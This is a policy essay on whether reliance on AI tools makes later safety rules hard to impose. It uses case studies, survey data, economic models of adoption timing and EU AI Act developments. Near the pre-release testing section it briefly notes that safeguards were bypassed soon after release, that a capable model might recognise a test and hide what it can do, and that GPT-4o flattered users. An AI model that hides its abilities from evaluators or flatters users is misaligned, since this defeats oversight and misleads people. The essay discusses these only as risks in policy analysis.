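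Fear of upsetting users probably contributed to the delay, since Trump credited TikTok with helping him win young voters. He had other reasons, such as his trade negotiations with China. The restriction was late and arguably weaker than Congress intended, which fits the fifth premise of the argument. But it had passed Congress with large majorities by requiring a change of owner, which allowed people to keep the app.

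### Australia's age limit

Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required large social media platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent people under 16 from having accounts. The limit was supposed to take accounts away from people who already had them. Neither children nor their parents face any penalty.

The platforms have removed millions of accounts, but most teenagers still use social media. *Early days, early insights* (2026), an evaluation by Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, surveyed 803 children aged 10 to 15 before the limit took effect and again about three months later. The share with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%. The share who had used one in the previous four weeks, with or without their own account, fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reports a similar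 finding from a study of 408 adolescents, in which more than 85% of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms after three months.

The most recent evidence, from July 2026, is no more encouraging. Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026) describes a survey of 136 teenagers aged 14 and 15. Fifty-seven had lost an account, but 105 had kept or created one, so at least 26 had lost one account and still had another.

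Children needed little ingenuity to keep their accounts. In eSafety's evaluation, the most common reason, given by 50.2%, was that the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. The platform had estimated their age incorrectly for 18.2%, and 37.1% had listed their age as 16 or over. eSafety's compliance update, *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), adds that some platforms let children repeat the same age check until they passed.

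Most of the Australians who were supposed to lose social media didn't, so the ban is weak evidence of how people react to losing it. It is more useful for judging whether officials retreat when a limit on a popular service goes badly, and so far they have not. In June the government announced that it would double the maximum fine to A$99 million and strengthen the regulator's powers to demand evidence (AdNews, *Penalties doubled for breaches of social media age ban*, 2026). By October the regulator was preparing a court case over Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube but had not yet filed it (Stanciuc, *Social media ban*, 2026). Meta says it has removed access to more than 750,000 accounts.

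Winning such a case may be difficult. eSafety says in *Five social media platforms flagged for compliance issues* that it has to prove a platform failed to take reasonable steps, and that finding children with accounts isn't enough. Reddit and a rights group are also challenging the law itself, and in November the High Court heard their arguments that the law restricts political communication, according to ABC News' *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (2026).

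The politics are easier than they would be for most AI systems, because the people who lose accounts are too young to vote. Their parents can vote, and about 68% of those in eSafety's survey supported the limit both before and after it began. *Parents back Australia's under-16 social media ban despite daily use* (Xinhua, 2026) reports even higher support, 88%, in a survey of 726 parents in Western Australia with children aged 8 or under. Nearly all of those parents used social media every day, but the limit didn't affect their own accounts, and most of their children were too young to miss having one.

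The limit may also have made social media slightly easier to give up. The share of surveyed children who thought most people their age used it fell from 85.1% to 74.0%, and the share who thought those without it were missing out fell from 43.3% to 36.3%. Quitting Snapchat is easier for a teenager when her friends quit too, because she loses less contact with them. But the changes are modest, and nearly two thirds of the children said the limit had not affected them at all.

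### Stockholm's congestion charge

Drivers in Stockholm came to support a charge they had to pay to enter the city centre, as Eliasson (2014) describes in *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome*. The city's mayor had promised not to introduce the charge, but the Green party demanded a trial in return for supporting the national government. About two thirds of the public initially opposed the charge, and 39% of newspaper articles about it were negative, while 3% were positive.

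The trial began in January 2006. On weekdays, drivers paid the equivalent of €1 to €2, depending on the hour, each time they crossed the inner-city boundary. Traffic across the boundary fell by about 22%, and congestion by 30% to 50%. In a September referendum, 53% of the city's voters chose to keep the charge. Support reached about 70% in 2011, and by then no political party wanted to abolish it.

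Eliasson found that support for the charge had risen in every group while beliefs about its effects had changed little, so the rise can't be explained only by people discovering that the charge worked. Changes in how much people personally gained or lost also explained little. Many people did not notice that their own travel or attitudes had changed, and surveys of what people remembered missed about three quarters of the fall in car trips and more than half of the change in attitudes.

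Eliasson thinks people came to see the charge differently. Few had firm opinions about congestion charges before the debate, so they judged the charge by their views of something more familiar. They tended to dislike it if they thought of it as a toll or a tax, and to approve if they thought of it as an environmental measure. Once the charge was in place, parties stopped arguing about whether it should exist and began arguing about how to spend the money. Loss aversion may also have begun to increase support for the charge, because abolishing it would have meant giving up quieter streets and new roads that the revenue was going to fund.

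A comparison with other cities supports the idea that experience mattered. Helsinki and Lyon had no congestion charge. Their residents held similar views to Stockholm's residents on the environment and other relevant subjects, but were about as hostile to charges as Stockholm's residents had been before the trial there.

Public acceptance of a congestion charge did not extend to higher charges. Börjesson reports in *Long-Term Effects of the Swedish Congestion Charges* that in 2016 Stockholm raised its peak charge by 75% and began to charge drivers on a motorway that had been free. Support, which had risen for almost a decade, then fell. Support also fell in Gothenburg, Sweden's second city, after the charge increased there. Gothenburg had introduced its charge in 2013, and although support rose afterwards, 57% of voters opposed the charge in a 2014 referendum. The city kept it anyway because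 it needed the revenue.

Living under a rule can therefore reduce opposition to it in several ways. People may find that the loss is smaller than they feared, see a benefit they had doubted, adjust their habits, or stop thinking of the rule as reversible. Stockholm's drivers were well placed for all of these. They could still drive into the city for a euro or two, and those who paid also got emptier roads.

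A clinic that loses its record-writing tool would be in a worse position. Its doctors would notice the extra typing every evening but not the allergies the tool would have left out. Experience could increase their opposition if the work took longer than they expected, as it did for the South Korean volunteers. A regulator who hopes that people will get used to a restriction needs to make the benefit as visible as the loss, for example by publishing the number of omissions before and during a suspension.

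### When dependence makes people want more safety

Dependence can also make people demand stricter rules. Few people who fly regularly want airlines to skip inspections, because they would be on board if something failed. Culpepper and Thelen make a similar point about electricity customers, who cannot do without the grid and so want the state to stop its owner from exploiting them.

Passengers were prepared to give up the Boeing 737 MAX because they depended on flying, not on that particular aircraft. After two crashes killed 346 people, regulators around the world grounded it in March 2019, and the United States kept it grounded for 20 months. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, but travellers could fly on other models, and many told pollsters that they would avoid the MAX even after it returned.

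The same distinction applies to AI. Suppose the doctors at a clinic saw 40 patients a day before they adopted the record-writing tool and see 50 with it. If they lost it, they would see only 34 at first. With a repaired version, which makes the doctor confirm each patient's allergies before saving a note, they would see 48. Withdrawing the tool would mean 16 fewer patients a day, while replacing it with the repaired version would mean only 2 fewer. The clinic depends on having a tool of this kind, because without one it would see fewer patients than it did before it had any AI, but it doesn't depend on the faulty version, because with the repaired one it would still see more.

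The clinic might therefore oppose a ban but support a rule requiring the repair, especially if patients could sue it over missing allergies. The rule might also protect the clinic from competitors who save time by skipping the check. This seriously weakens the argument that dependence makes safety restrictions politically hard, because many restrictions only change how a system works.

The comparison with aviation is limited because passengers die in the crashes that safety rules prevent, whereas AI often harms people other than its users. Someone who uses an image generator to make a fake nude photograph of a classmate gains nothing from a rule against such images. Users may also not believe in a risk they share. Everyone can see that planes crash, but a bookkeeper may see no connection between her invoice software and a warning that advanced AI could escape human control.

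Sometimes users value the unsafe feature itself, as they may have valued GPT-4o's flattery. An AI agent that asks permission before every payment is safer than one that doesn't, but it saves its user less time. In other cases there may be no safe version to offer. If a model can help design a virus, and nobody knows how to remove that ability without ruining the model for medical research, researchers who rely on it would have to give it up or accept the danger.

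### What surveys say about AI rules

Most Americans are worried about AI and want the government to regulate it. Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025) cites a survey in which 72% of adults had concerns about AI, and predicts that public alarm will lead to new rules, as it did with earlier technologies. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, 80% wanted the government to maintain rules on AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development. Pew found that 58% were more worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21% were more worried that it would go too far.

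AI companies therefore seem to have less public goodwill than the platforms Culpepper and Thelen studied. In 2018, even after false stories had spread on social media during a presidential election, 56% of Americans wanted technology companies to restrict false information online, and only 39% wanted the government to do so. An official who regulates AI may have less reason to fear the public than one who regulated Google or Amazon then.

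These headline figures combine people who use AI at work every day with people who have never tried it. Comparing the two groups would be more useful, but a difference between them would not by itself show that using AI changes people's views, because people who already like AI are more likely to use it.

Suppose a population has 50 enthusiasts, 20% of whom want strict rules on AI, and 50 sceptics, 80% of whom do. Suppose also that 40 of the enthusiasts use AI, but only 10 of the sceptics. Among the 50 users, 8 enthusiasts and 8 sceptics would want strict rules, or 32%. Among the 50 non-users, 2 enthusiasts and 32 sceptics would want them, or 68%. The gap is 36 percentage points, even though using AI has not changed anyone's mind.

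The gap between TikTok's users and non-users, 33 points in early 2025, could have arisen in much the same way. Users were also younger, and younger adults may be less worried about China whether or not they use the app. A single survey cannot separate the effect of using a technology from the attitudes people already had. To find out whether using AI makes people oppose rules, researchers would have to question the same people before and after they adopted it, or give access to a random half of a group.

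### The 2026 midterms

Elections are a tougher test of opinion than surveys because voters have to weigh AI against their other concerns. In November 2026 the Democrats won both houses of Congress. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, reports that candidates of both parties had campaigned on job losses, electricity bills that they blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. The firm expects AI to be at the top of the new Congress's agenda.

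AI does not seem to have decided many votes, however. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), an analysis by the publication Transformer, concludes that AI mattered mainly in some local races and ballot measures. Campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly, while groups that favoured safety rules did well. Transformer thinks strong AI legislation is now much more likely, although President Trump would still have to sign it.

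Candidates could criticise the AI industry without obvious punishment from the millions of voters who use its products, which is some evidence against the idea that widespread use already protects AI from regulation. But the candidates mostly promised to protect jobs, household budgets and children, and few voters would have expected those promises to take away a tool they used at work.

### Supporting rules and giving something up

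General support for regulation is weak evidence of how people would react to losing a tool. A survey question about "AI safety rules" lets respondents imagine rules that bind someone else, such as a careless company or a foreign government, and it usually mentions no drawbacks. The Gallup question did mention slower development, but that affects future models. A person could consistently accept a limit on training new models and still be furious if her employer had to switch off a model she already uses. Similarly, the owners of banned cars in Milan still wanted Italy to become climate neutral.

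Surveys also count every answer equally, unlike officials. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 voters work in clinics that use the record-writing tool, and that 80% of all voters, including all 100 of these, support safety rules for medical AI. Asked about suspending this tool until its provider repairs it, 600 of the other 900 voters agree, but only 30 of the 100 users do. The suspension still has the support of 63% of voters. But the 70 users who oppose it know exactly what they would lose and may contact their representatives, while most of the 600 supporters who don't use the tool will soon forget the question.

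## Which rules have to come before dependence

Users resist an early rule less than a late one because they aren't losing a tool they already have. If a regulator had required an allergy check before the record-writing tool went on sale, no clinic would have had a routine to defend. But an early rule is also easier to get wrong. The regulator might not have known at that stage that the tool would leave out allergies, which is the Collingridge dilemma again.

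### What an open option is worth

When a choice is hard to reverse and useful information will arrive later, being able to wait has a value in itself, which economists call option value.

Suppose a health service can put an AI tool into all its clinics now, or wait a year to see how the tool performs abroad. There is an 80% chance that the tool works well and brings a total gain of $100 million, and a 20% chance that it has a serious fault, which would cost $300 million if the clinics could not give the tool up. Adopting it now is worth $20 million on average (0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300). Waiting loses $10 million of the gain but lets the service avoid a faulty tool, so it is worth $72 million on average (0.8 × 90). The option to wait is worth the difference, $52 million.

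If the clinics could drop a faulty tool at a total loss of only $20 million, adopting now would be worth $76 million, and waiting would be a mistake. Dependence strengthens the case for caution because it makes the tool harder to drop.

Option value can be an argument for delaying AI rules or for adopting them early. A government that waits may write a better rule, but it may also lose the chance to restrict the technology at all. Climate policy involves a similar choice. According to *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), waiting can be best if scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, while slow learning and nearby tipping points favour early action. It reports that for realistic climate figures, irreversibility usually matters more than the benefit of waiting to learn, which supports a carbon tax soon, but nobody has figures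 of that quality for AI.

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how firms adopt AI, adds that a postponed decision is a real option only if the firm has a credible right to act later. The same is true of governments. A minister who could legally withdraw a tool but would never dare to has not kept the option open.

### Learning from time and learning from use

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each sector can switch from an old, safe technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be harmful, and some sectors that have switched will then be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely. A sector should switch once

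yearly gain from switching > μ × λ × η × loss from being stuck

Here μ is the current probability that the technology is dangerous, λ is the yearly rate at which a danger would become apparent, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. If η were zero, every sector should switch as soon as the new technology was better, because the only reason for caution in this model is the difficulty of switching back.

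In one illustration, the new technology has a 20% chance of being dangerous, any danger would take an average of 20 years to appear, and half of the sectors that had switched to the technology would be stuck with it. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability of danger would still be about 8%. Under the equations, every sector stays on the old technology for about 18 years, and all have switched after about 40.

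If the new technology improves faster, sectors should start switching sooner, after about 9 years, but finish later, after almost 60. They should finish later because a more capable technology does more damage if it goes wrong, and a short delay matters little when the eventual gains are enormous. These timetables depend heavily on the assumptions that the new technology starts out no better than the old one and that a disaster does damage worth between one and five times a sector's output. If the damage were smaller than the benefits, faster improvement would justify faster adoption.

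In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, firms adopt a new technology too early because they ignore part of the harm to others. The two economists suggest taxes, or a rule that lets low-risk sectors adopt freely while the most dangerous ones wait until a set date. Under such a rule, for example, bookkeepers might adopt AI while clinics waited.

The model assumes that society learns about harm over time, no matter how few people use the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing, where harm appears only when people use the technology and is more likely to appear as use grows.

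Suppose an AI system brings benefits of 10 a year, would do 30 of damage a year if it were harmful, and has a 40% chance of being harmful. Over two years, the choices have these average values:

| Choice in the first year | Harm appears only in use | A laboratory can find the harm within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt everywhere, with the option of stopping | +4 | +4 |
| Adopt everywhere, with no way back | −4 | −4 |
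| Wait | 0 | +6 |

Adopting everywhere loses an average of 2 in the first year (10 − 0.4 × 30), but it shows whether the system is harmful. If people can stop using a harmful system, the second year is worth an average of 6, because there is a 60% chance of gaining 10. If they can't stop, there is also a 40% chance of losing another 20, which makes the two-year total negative. When only use reveals the harm, the government learns nothing by waiting, so it still has no good reason to adopt in the second year.

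Gans therefore concludes that even a fairly pessimistic government may do best by speeding up adoption, as long as it is reversible. If adoption is irreversible, an optimistic government should slow it down, while a pessimistic one may still want a limited trial.

A laboratory can check whether an AI tool omits allergies from its notes on a thousand recorded appointments, but it can't easily find out how three years of using the tool will affect doctors' memories. Gans points out that testing before release works well for medicines and building materials, but less well when harm depends on how people change their behaviour. Loss of skill is a harm of that type, so a government can't learn much about dependence without letting some people become dependent.

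*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines the two kinds of learning. It recommends an "adaptive speed limit", a cap on how much a technology can scale up in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this gives the best worst-case result even if the company knows more than the regulator and ignores some of the harm. It is the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would never have a reason to abandon halfway. For example, a health regulator might let 100 clinics use a tool in the first year and 500 in the second, but hold the number at 100 if errors appeared.

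### When the government loses power while it learns

These models assume the government can act on what it learns. Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, thinks the government may learn too late to act. Gans treats adoption as either reversible or irreversible from the start, whereas Callander expects it to become less reversible as the industry grows and gains political power. He describes regulation as a race between policymakers trying to learn and an industry becoming strong enough to block them.

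In Callander's account, an industry's power depends on how many votes it can deliver and where, how sympathetic the public is, and how much money it has. An AI company with 300 employees in one city may have plenty of money but hardly any votes. If its tool spreads to 4,000 clinics, it gains sympathetic users in every electoral district. Dependence can therefore give a company kinds of influence that it could not easily buy.

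One of Callander's remedies is to stop economic power from turning into political power. A legislature could create an independent agency for AI before the industry becomes too strong, or at least decide early which existing agency is in charge, so that companies cannot look for the most sympathetic one. Callander asks how different American finance might look if the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had existed before the abuses of the 2000s. He acknowledges that an industry can capture its regulator. Politicians can also disable one, as when the Trump administration ordered the bureau's staff to stop most of their work in February 2025.

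His other remedy is to shape the industry so that no company has every source of power. For example, a law might prevent the richest model developers from owning the firms that sell AI tools to clinics. Those firms might then support a safety rule for developers, particularly if they could switch to another model.

Callander doesn't test the argument with data. New York limited ride-hailing licences in 2018, after the services had grown and an earlier attempt had failed, so an industry's growth doesn't always make later restrictions less likely. Scandals and organised opponents can make them more likely again.

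### The cost of waiting in numbers

Suppose an early rule would cost society $10 million and prevent a certain harm. Without the rule, there is a 20% chance that the harm appears, and it would cost $200 million. The government could still prevent it with a late restriction costing $30 million, but that restriction passes only with probability q. In millions of dollars, the average cost of waiting is

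0.2 × [30q + 200(1 − q)] = 40 − 34q

If the late restriction has a 90% chance of passing, waiting costs $9.4 million and is slightly cheaper than the early rule. If the chance is 50%, waiting costs $23 million. The early rule is cheaper whenever the chance is below about 88%.

Early action can make sense even when a late restriction is likely. In this example, a government that is 80% confident of being able to act later should still act now. But the answer depends on the other numbers. If the early rule cost $25 million, acting early would be cheaper only if q were below about 0.44.

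### When the early rule misses

The calculation holds only if the early rule prevents the harm. A regulator who writes a rule before people use a tool may target the wrong fault. For example, the rule might require the record-writing tool to spell drug names correctly when the real problem is that it leaves out allergies. Society then bears the burden of the early rule and still faces the harm.

If the rule has a probability a of aiming at the right fault, acting early costs 10 + (1 − a)(40 − 34q) on average. The last column shows the result when a is one half:

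| Chance that a late restriction passes | Cost of waiting | Early rule that works | Early rule with a 50% chance of working |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9.4 | 10 | 14.7 |
| 70% | 16.2 | 10 | 18.1 |
| 50% | 23.0 | 10 | 21.5 |
| 30% | 29.8 | 10 | 24.9 |

If an early rule has a 50% chance of working, acting early is cheaper only if q is below about 0.59. If that chance is 25% or less, acting early never saves money, even if a late restriction is certain to fail.

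A rule that misses the problem can also change the chance of fixing it later. Legislators may think they have already dealt with AI and be reluctant to return to it. If this lowered q from 50% to 40%, the rule with even odds would cost $23.2 million, a little more than waiting. But the rule might leave behind an agency that has trained inspectors and routinely collects error reports. If that raised q to 70%, acting early would cost $18.1 million.

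### Which harms justify early action

**Severe or irreversible harm.** If the harm in the example cost $1 billion instead of $200 million, waiting would cost $25.4 million even with a 90% chance of a late restriction. The early rule would be cheaper unless the government was about 98% sure that it could act later. Irreversible harm also belongs in this category, because if the late restriction fails, a second attempt cannot undo the damage.

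Fast uptake and late warning signs should be considered together, because the political difficulty of restricting a tool depends on how many people rely on it by the time its harm appears. Suppose 100 clinics use a tool and the number doubles every six months. A restriction will affect 200 clinics if a fault takes six months to notice, and 6,400 if it takes three years.

Waiting to restrict an AI system costs more when the system has few substitutes. Clinics that can switch to a safe rival lose little from a restriction and have less reason to fight it. If there is no safe rival, the late restriction might cost $80 million instead of $30 million, and its chance of passing might fall from 90% to 60%. The cost of waiting would then rise from $9.4 million to $25.6 million.

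The record-writing tool does not meet these tests very well. If clinics compared a sample of notes with the recordings, they could notice missing allergies within weeks. The provider could then send out a fix, and rival tools exist. An early rule requiring such comparisons would take little effort to follow and seems more sensible than keeping the tool off the market. A companion chatbot for children is a stronger candidate for an early limit. Children might take it up quickly, any effect on their development could take years to show, and a child attached to one character may not accept another.

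If a model could help someone make a dangerous virus, the potential harm is severe enough to justify acting early, even if hardly anyone relies on that ability. Dependence matters in this case mainly if thousands of people also use the same model for ordinary work.

The tests can also conflict. When warning signs come late, the government has more reason to act early but knows less about what to forbid.

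### The case for waiting

In the worked example, there is a four-in-five chance that the harm never appears, in which case the early rule's $10 million is wasted. If the government were certain to pass a late restriction, waiting would cost only $6 million on average. The case for waiting is therefore strong wherever governments have shown they can restrict something people use, as the United States did with CFC spray cans.

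Early rules also have victims who are hard to see. If a rule delays a good diagnostic system by two years, some patients will die of illnesses the system would have caught. They will never know this, so they can't lobby against the rule.

Acting late on AI may be easier than it was with lead or asbestos, since most firms still use it lightly and providers can repair software already in use. Regulators may also learn things from real-world use that they can't learn from laboratory tests.

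Governments can also discourage harm without deciding in advance what to ban. In a later paper, Gans finds that tools that apply after harm occurs, particularly legal liability, do better than early restrictions in many scenarios. A provider that expects to pay for missed allergies has a reason to look for them, even if no regulator has thought of the problem. But a company worth $50 million cannot pay for $200 million of damage, and money can't reverse a catastrophe. Liability can also deter useful work. Gans's earlier paper cites research finding that patenting on medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability.

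Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* raises further objections to acting on precaution alone. Strict rules could drive AI development to countries with less oversight, and a principle based on uncertainty gives little guidance about what to regulate. Callander's argument adds the danger that early companies may lobby for technical standards that suit their own approach, leaving users with fewer alternatives if that approach later proves unsafe.

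Waiting to learn more about an AI system doesn't help if the government is losing its power to restrict the system faster than it is learning. Someone who favours waiting should therefore be able to say what evidence would justify a restriction, who could impose it, and why they would still be willing to do so after a few million more people had adopted the system.

### Limiting training while existing models keep running

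Barnett is more cautious about the most dangerous AI. In an August 2026 paper, Barnett lists 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI and rates how hard each would be to reverse. Barnett rates five as "almost impossible" to reverse, including the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model, and six as "difficult", including societal dependence on AI.

Barnett rates the influence of AI companies as "reversible", which is more optimistic than Callander's view. Barnett also expects company influence and societal dependence to worsen each other. These ratings are Barnett's judgements, and the paper doesn't measure how quickly dependence forms or how long it lasts.

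Barnett argues that nobody knows where the points of no return are, so governments should act before they see a clear warning. Most of the steps Barnett recommends are preparations. Governments would track AI chips, keep chip production concentrated in a few places, develop ways to tell whether chips are training models or running them, collect information about new models' abilities, and begin talks with rival countries. If they later decided to restrain AI, they would ban training runs above a certain size and let people keep using existing models.

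This would avoid the political problem if the danger came from models that did not yet exist, but it would not help with a fault in a model people already used, such as the one behind the clinics' tool.

A long training limit could increase dependence on faulty models. If it slowed the replacement of old models, clinics would keep the same model for longer and build more of their work around it. Barnett would allow some small or narrow training runs, which might be enough to repair a tool, but the limit would have to permit such repairs.

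The problem is worse if people discover a catastrophic ability in a model after its release. Barnett's plan would then require governments to monitor how people run the model, including on small clusters of chips. Inspectors might be able to allow safe tasks, such as writing clinic notes, and block dangerous ones. If they couldn't, they would have to take the model away from the clinics. A promise to delete it might not satisfy other countries because, according to Barnett, nobody has found a way to verify that every copy is gone.

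So the plan would make such a confrontation less likely by keeping more dangerous models out of use. If one came into use anyway, the government would face the same objections to withdrawing it as before.

### Tools a government can put in place early

| Instrument | When it takes effect | Effect on existing users | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing legal power | When officials use it | None until then | Officials may not dare to use it |
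| Pre-release test | Before the first users | None | It can miss harms that appear only in use |
| Trigger tied to user numbers | As use spreads | New duties may raise prices or slow growth | The number of users is a poor measure of dependence |
| Review date | On a date set in advance | They may lose the system if its approval lapses | Users and companies can lobby for an extension |

Standing legal powers suit a government that expects trouble but doesn't know what kind. Winter and Bullock want governments to build expertise, testing capacity, whistleblower protections and flexible legal powers now, and avoid heavy rules until they need them. Taxpayers would pay most of the cost.

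Suppose such preparations cost $2 million in the worked example and raised the chance of passing a late restriction from 50% to 85%. The average cost, including the preparations, would be $13.1 million. An early rule that was sure to work would still be cheaper, at $10 million, but one with a 50% chance of targeting the wrong thing would cost $21.5 million on average. Preparation is therefore most useful when the government doesn't know what to restrict.

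The EU already has some of these powers. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, confirms that the EU's AI Office can withdraw or recall AI systems under its supervision. The office does not need a new law each time it finds a dangerous system, although it would still have to deal with objections from the people who used it.

**Pre-release tests** are well timed politically because the product has no users yet. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the public lost nothing it was already using. But a test works only if someone can block the release of a model that fails. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that under OpenAI's proposal for federal testing, a developer could release its model if the government's evaluators missed their deadline. An understaffed evaluator would then do little more than delay a release.

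Even well-funded tests can miss dangers. The Centre for Future Generations' essay *Why we should regulate AI before development*, which discusses earlier models, notes that users bypassed ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release. It also says that further training could remove a model's safeguards for as little as $200, and that a sufficiently capable model might recognise a test and hide what it can do. It concludes that governments should also decide which systems are too risky to build. These limits would apply even earlier than pre-release tests, but regulators would have less evidence to base them on.

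**Rules triggered by user numbers** would add duties as a system spread. The EU already does this for online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users there. Its 2026 amendments give the European Commission authority over AI systems that qualify as very large platforms or search engines, or are built into them.

Recent American proposals for advanced AI use other thresholds. Anthropic's June 2026 framework would cover models that could cause a catastrophe, and adds revenue and spending thresholds to identify very large developers. The proposed FRONTIER Act bases its requirements on the developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). These thresholds make sense for finding dangerous models, but they would miss a small company whose modest model had become essential to half the country's clinics.

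User numbers would be an improvement but still wouldn't measure dependence. A million people who occasionally ask a chatbot for recipes could give it up more easily than ten ambulance services could give up their dispatch system. A better trigger for public services might be the share of work that depends on one system. For example, once a single tool wrote the notes for 20% of a region's clinics, its provider might have to report errors and the clinics might have to show that they could work without it. The trigger should come early enough for them to prepare, because once a tool is essential, even a modest new duty could be politically difficult.

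**Review dates** change what happens when officials do nothing. Without a review date, an AI tool stays in use until officials decide to restrict it. If its approval expires after three years, it stays in use only if officials renew it. Clinics that use the tool also know from the start that renewal isn't guaranteed, which weakens any later claim that they couldn't have planned for a change. But officials can put off a deadline, as President Trump did repeatedly with the one for TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a US ban.

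Reviews can also correct rules that were poorly targeted. The AI Act requires officials to keep its list of banned practices under review. The original list did not specifically cover AI tools that make sexual images of people without their consent. The EU added these tools in 2026, along with systems that produce child sexual abuse material, after both had spread. The bans took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the law firm Garrigues.

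### Amodei's proposals

In his November 2026 essay, Amodei asked for several rules that would apply before customers depended on a model. Developers of the most advanced AI would have to assess its risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their companies. The government could block risky training, and developers would have to wait before using a much stronger new model to help build its successor.

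These rules would take little from present users, who would keep the models they had. Amodei also argues that the danger of AI depends on how people build and govern it. This differs from Acemoglu and Lensman's main model, in which a technology is either dangerous or not and people can only find out which. If developers can use extra time to make an AI model safer, a delay is useful even if the government learns nothing from it. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that their speed limit still works when people can use the time to reduce the danger.

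However, the proposals are aimed mainly at catastrophes. A record-writing tool that slowly eroded doctors' skills would probably pass all the tests, and Amodei's rules would not stop clinics from becoming dependent on it.

These rules may still be hard to pass, even though they take almost nothing from users. According to the summary of Terry (2026), *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, the essay's proposals have met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". Dependence is therefore not the only obstacle to AI safety laws. Few users oppose a rule proposed early, but few people have been harmed by then, so there are few victims to campaign for it.

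### Why the EU postponed its rules

The EU passed its AI Act in 2024, fairly early in the spread of generative AI, but has since postponed some of the Act's most important requirements. These include risk management and human oversight for "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use to choose between job applicants.

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, for example in education and employment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
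| Systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The official reasons are that the technical standards meant to help companies comply were late, and so were the national bodies meant to supervise companies and check their systems. The EU says these delays made compliance more burdensome than it had expected. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that companies were supposed to have the standards and guidance before the duties began.

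The EU kept all the parts of the Act that were already in force, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendments. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* notes that the existing bans and the duties on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, continue to apply.

The postponement is weak evidence that dependence makes rules hard to impose, because the EU did not say that schools or employers couldn't manage without their AI systems. It is better evidence that passing a law early doesn't guarantee early protection. Legislators also have to fund the regulator and make sure someone writes the standards in time.

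The delay could still allow dependence to grow. An employer that buys a hiring system in January 2027 will have eleven months to reorganise recruitment around it before the duties begin. If the Act's exemption for most systems already on the market moves with the new dates, the employer may be able to keep using the system without the provider ever having to meet the new requirements.

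## How to restrict a relied-on system fairly

If employers adopt a hiring system before the EU's postponed rules begin, and it turns out to reject disabled applicants unfairly, the regulator will have to take it away from people who already rely on it. How the regulator does this will affect how much those people lose and how hard they resist.

### Three tests of a fair transition

American trade unions faced a similar problem when environmental rules threatened jobs in polluting industries. Their answer became known as a "just transition". Elcano Royal Institute's *From phasing-out to phasing-in*, a Spanish think tank's paper, quotes the International Labour Organisation's definition, under which the change should be "as fair and inclusive as possible to everyone concerned". A safety restriction also has to protect the people whom the system harms while the change is under way. A fair transition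 therefore has to pass three tests:

- **Speed:** the danger falls fast enough that people at risk do not suffer serious harm for the sake of other people's convenience.
- **Burden:** the losses do not land on those least able to bear them.
- **Participation:** those affected, including the people the system harms, can influence the decision.

Officials can check all three. After announcing the withdrawal of the record-writing tool, they could count the allergies it still omits each month. They could also compare each clinic's loss with its income, and list who took part in the consultation and what changed as a result. If only the provider and a large hospital chain replied, the consultation fails the participation test, even if anyone could have filled in the form.

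A transition can be fair in some ways but not others. The American ban on CFC inhalers gave manufacturers years to prepare, but left patients paying more for the same medicine.

### When the tests conflict

Restricting a tool quickly often conflicts with limiting the burden on its users, because the users who would lose most also need the most time. Small clinics may need a year to replace a tool that a hospital could replace in a month, much as small refiners needed longer to remove lead from gasoline. But when the tool omits an allergy, the danger is just as great in a small clinic, so an extra eleven months for small clinics would expose their patients to that danger for eleven months longer than the hospital's patients.

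Consultation takes time too. If the tool seriously injures one patient a week, about twelve more will be injured during a twelve-week consultation. Consultation can also make the burden less fair, because a hospital chain with lawyers will probably negotiate better terms than a single doctor in a village.

No formula settles every conflict. In *Legal Transitions*, the legal scholar Adler imagines a strict environmental code that causes many people to lose their jobs or income but prevents some early deaths. Adler does not know whether even a plausible method of adding up people's welfare could rank the world with the code against the one without it.

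When the danger is severe, officials should suspend the system first, hold a hearing within a few weeks and deal with the losses afterwards. They can compensate a clinic and hear its objections a week late, but they can't undo a death. The suspension should end automatically unless officials justify it at the hearing. Otherwise, they could avoid consultation altogether by calling everything an emergency. When the harm is slow or minor, they have time to consult first.

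### Seven forms of transition relief

According to the legal scholars Masur and Nash, governments usually ease the effects of a new rule by letting people carry on as before, which lawyers call grandfathering, or by paying them for having to stop. AI allows more options because providers can change a product that people are already using.

| Form of relief | Whom it helps most | How people can abuse it | When the danger is too urgent for it |
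|---|---|---|---|
| Notice period | Users who could switch if they had time | They lobby for an extension instead of preparing | Each month of use does more harm than the extra time saves |
| Staged deadlines | Users who need longest to convert | They exaggerate how long they need | The slowest users are also the most dangerous ones |
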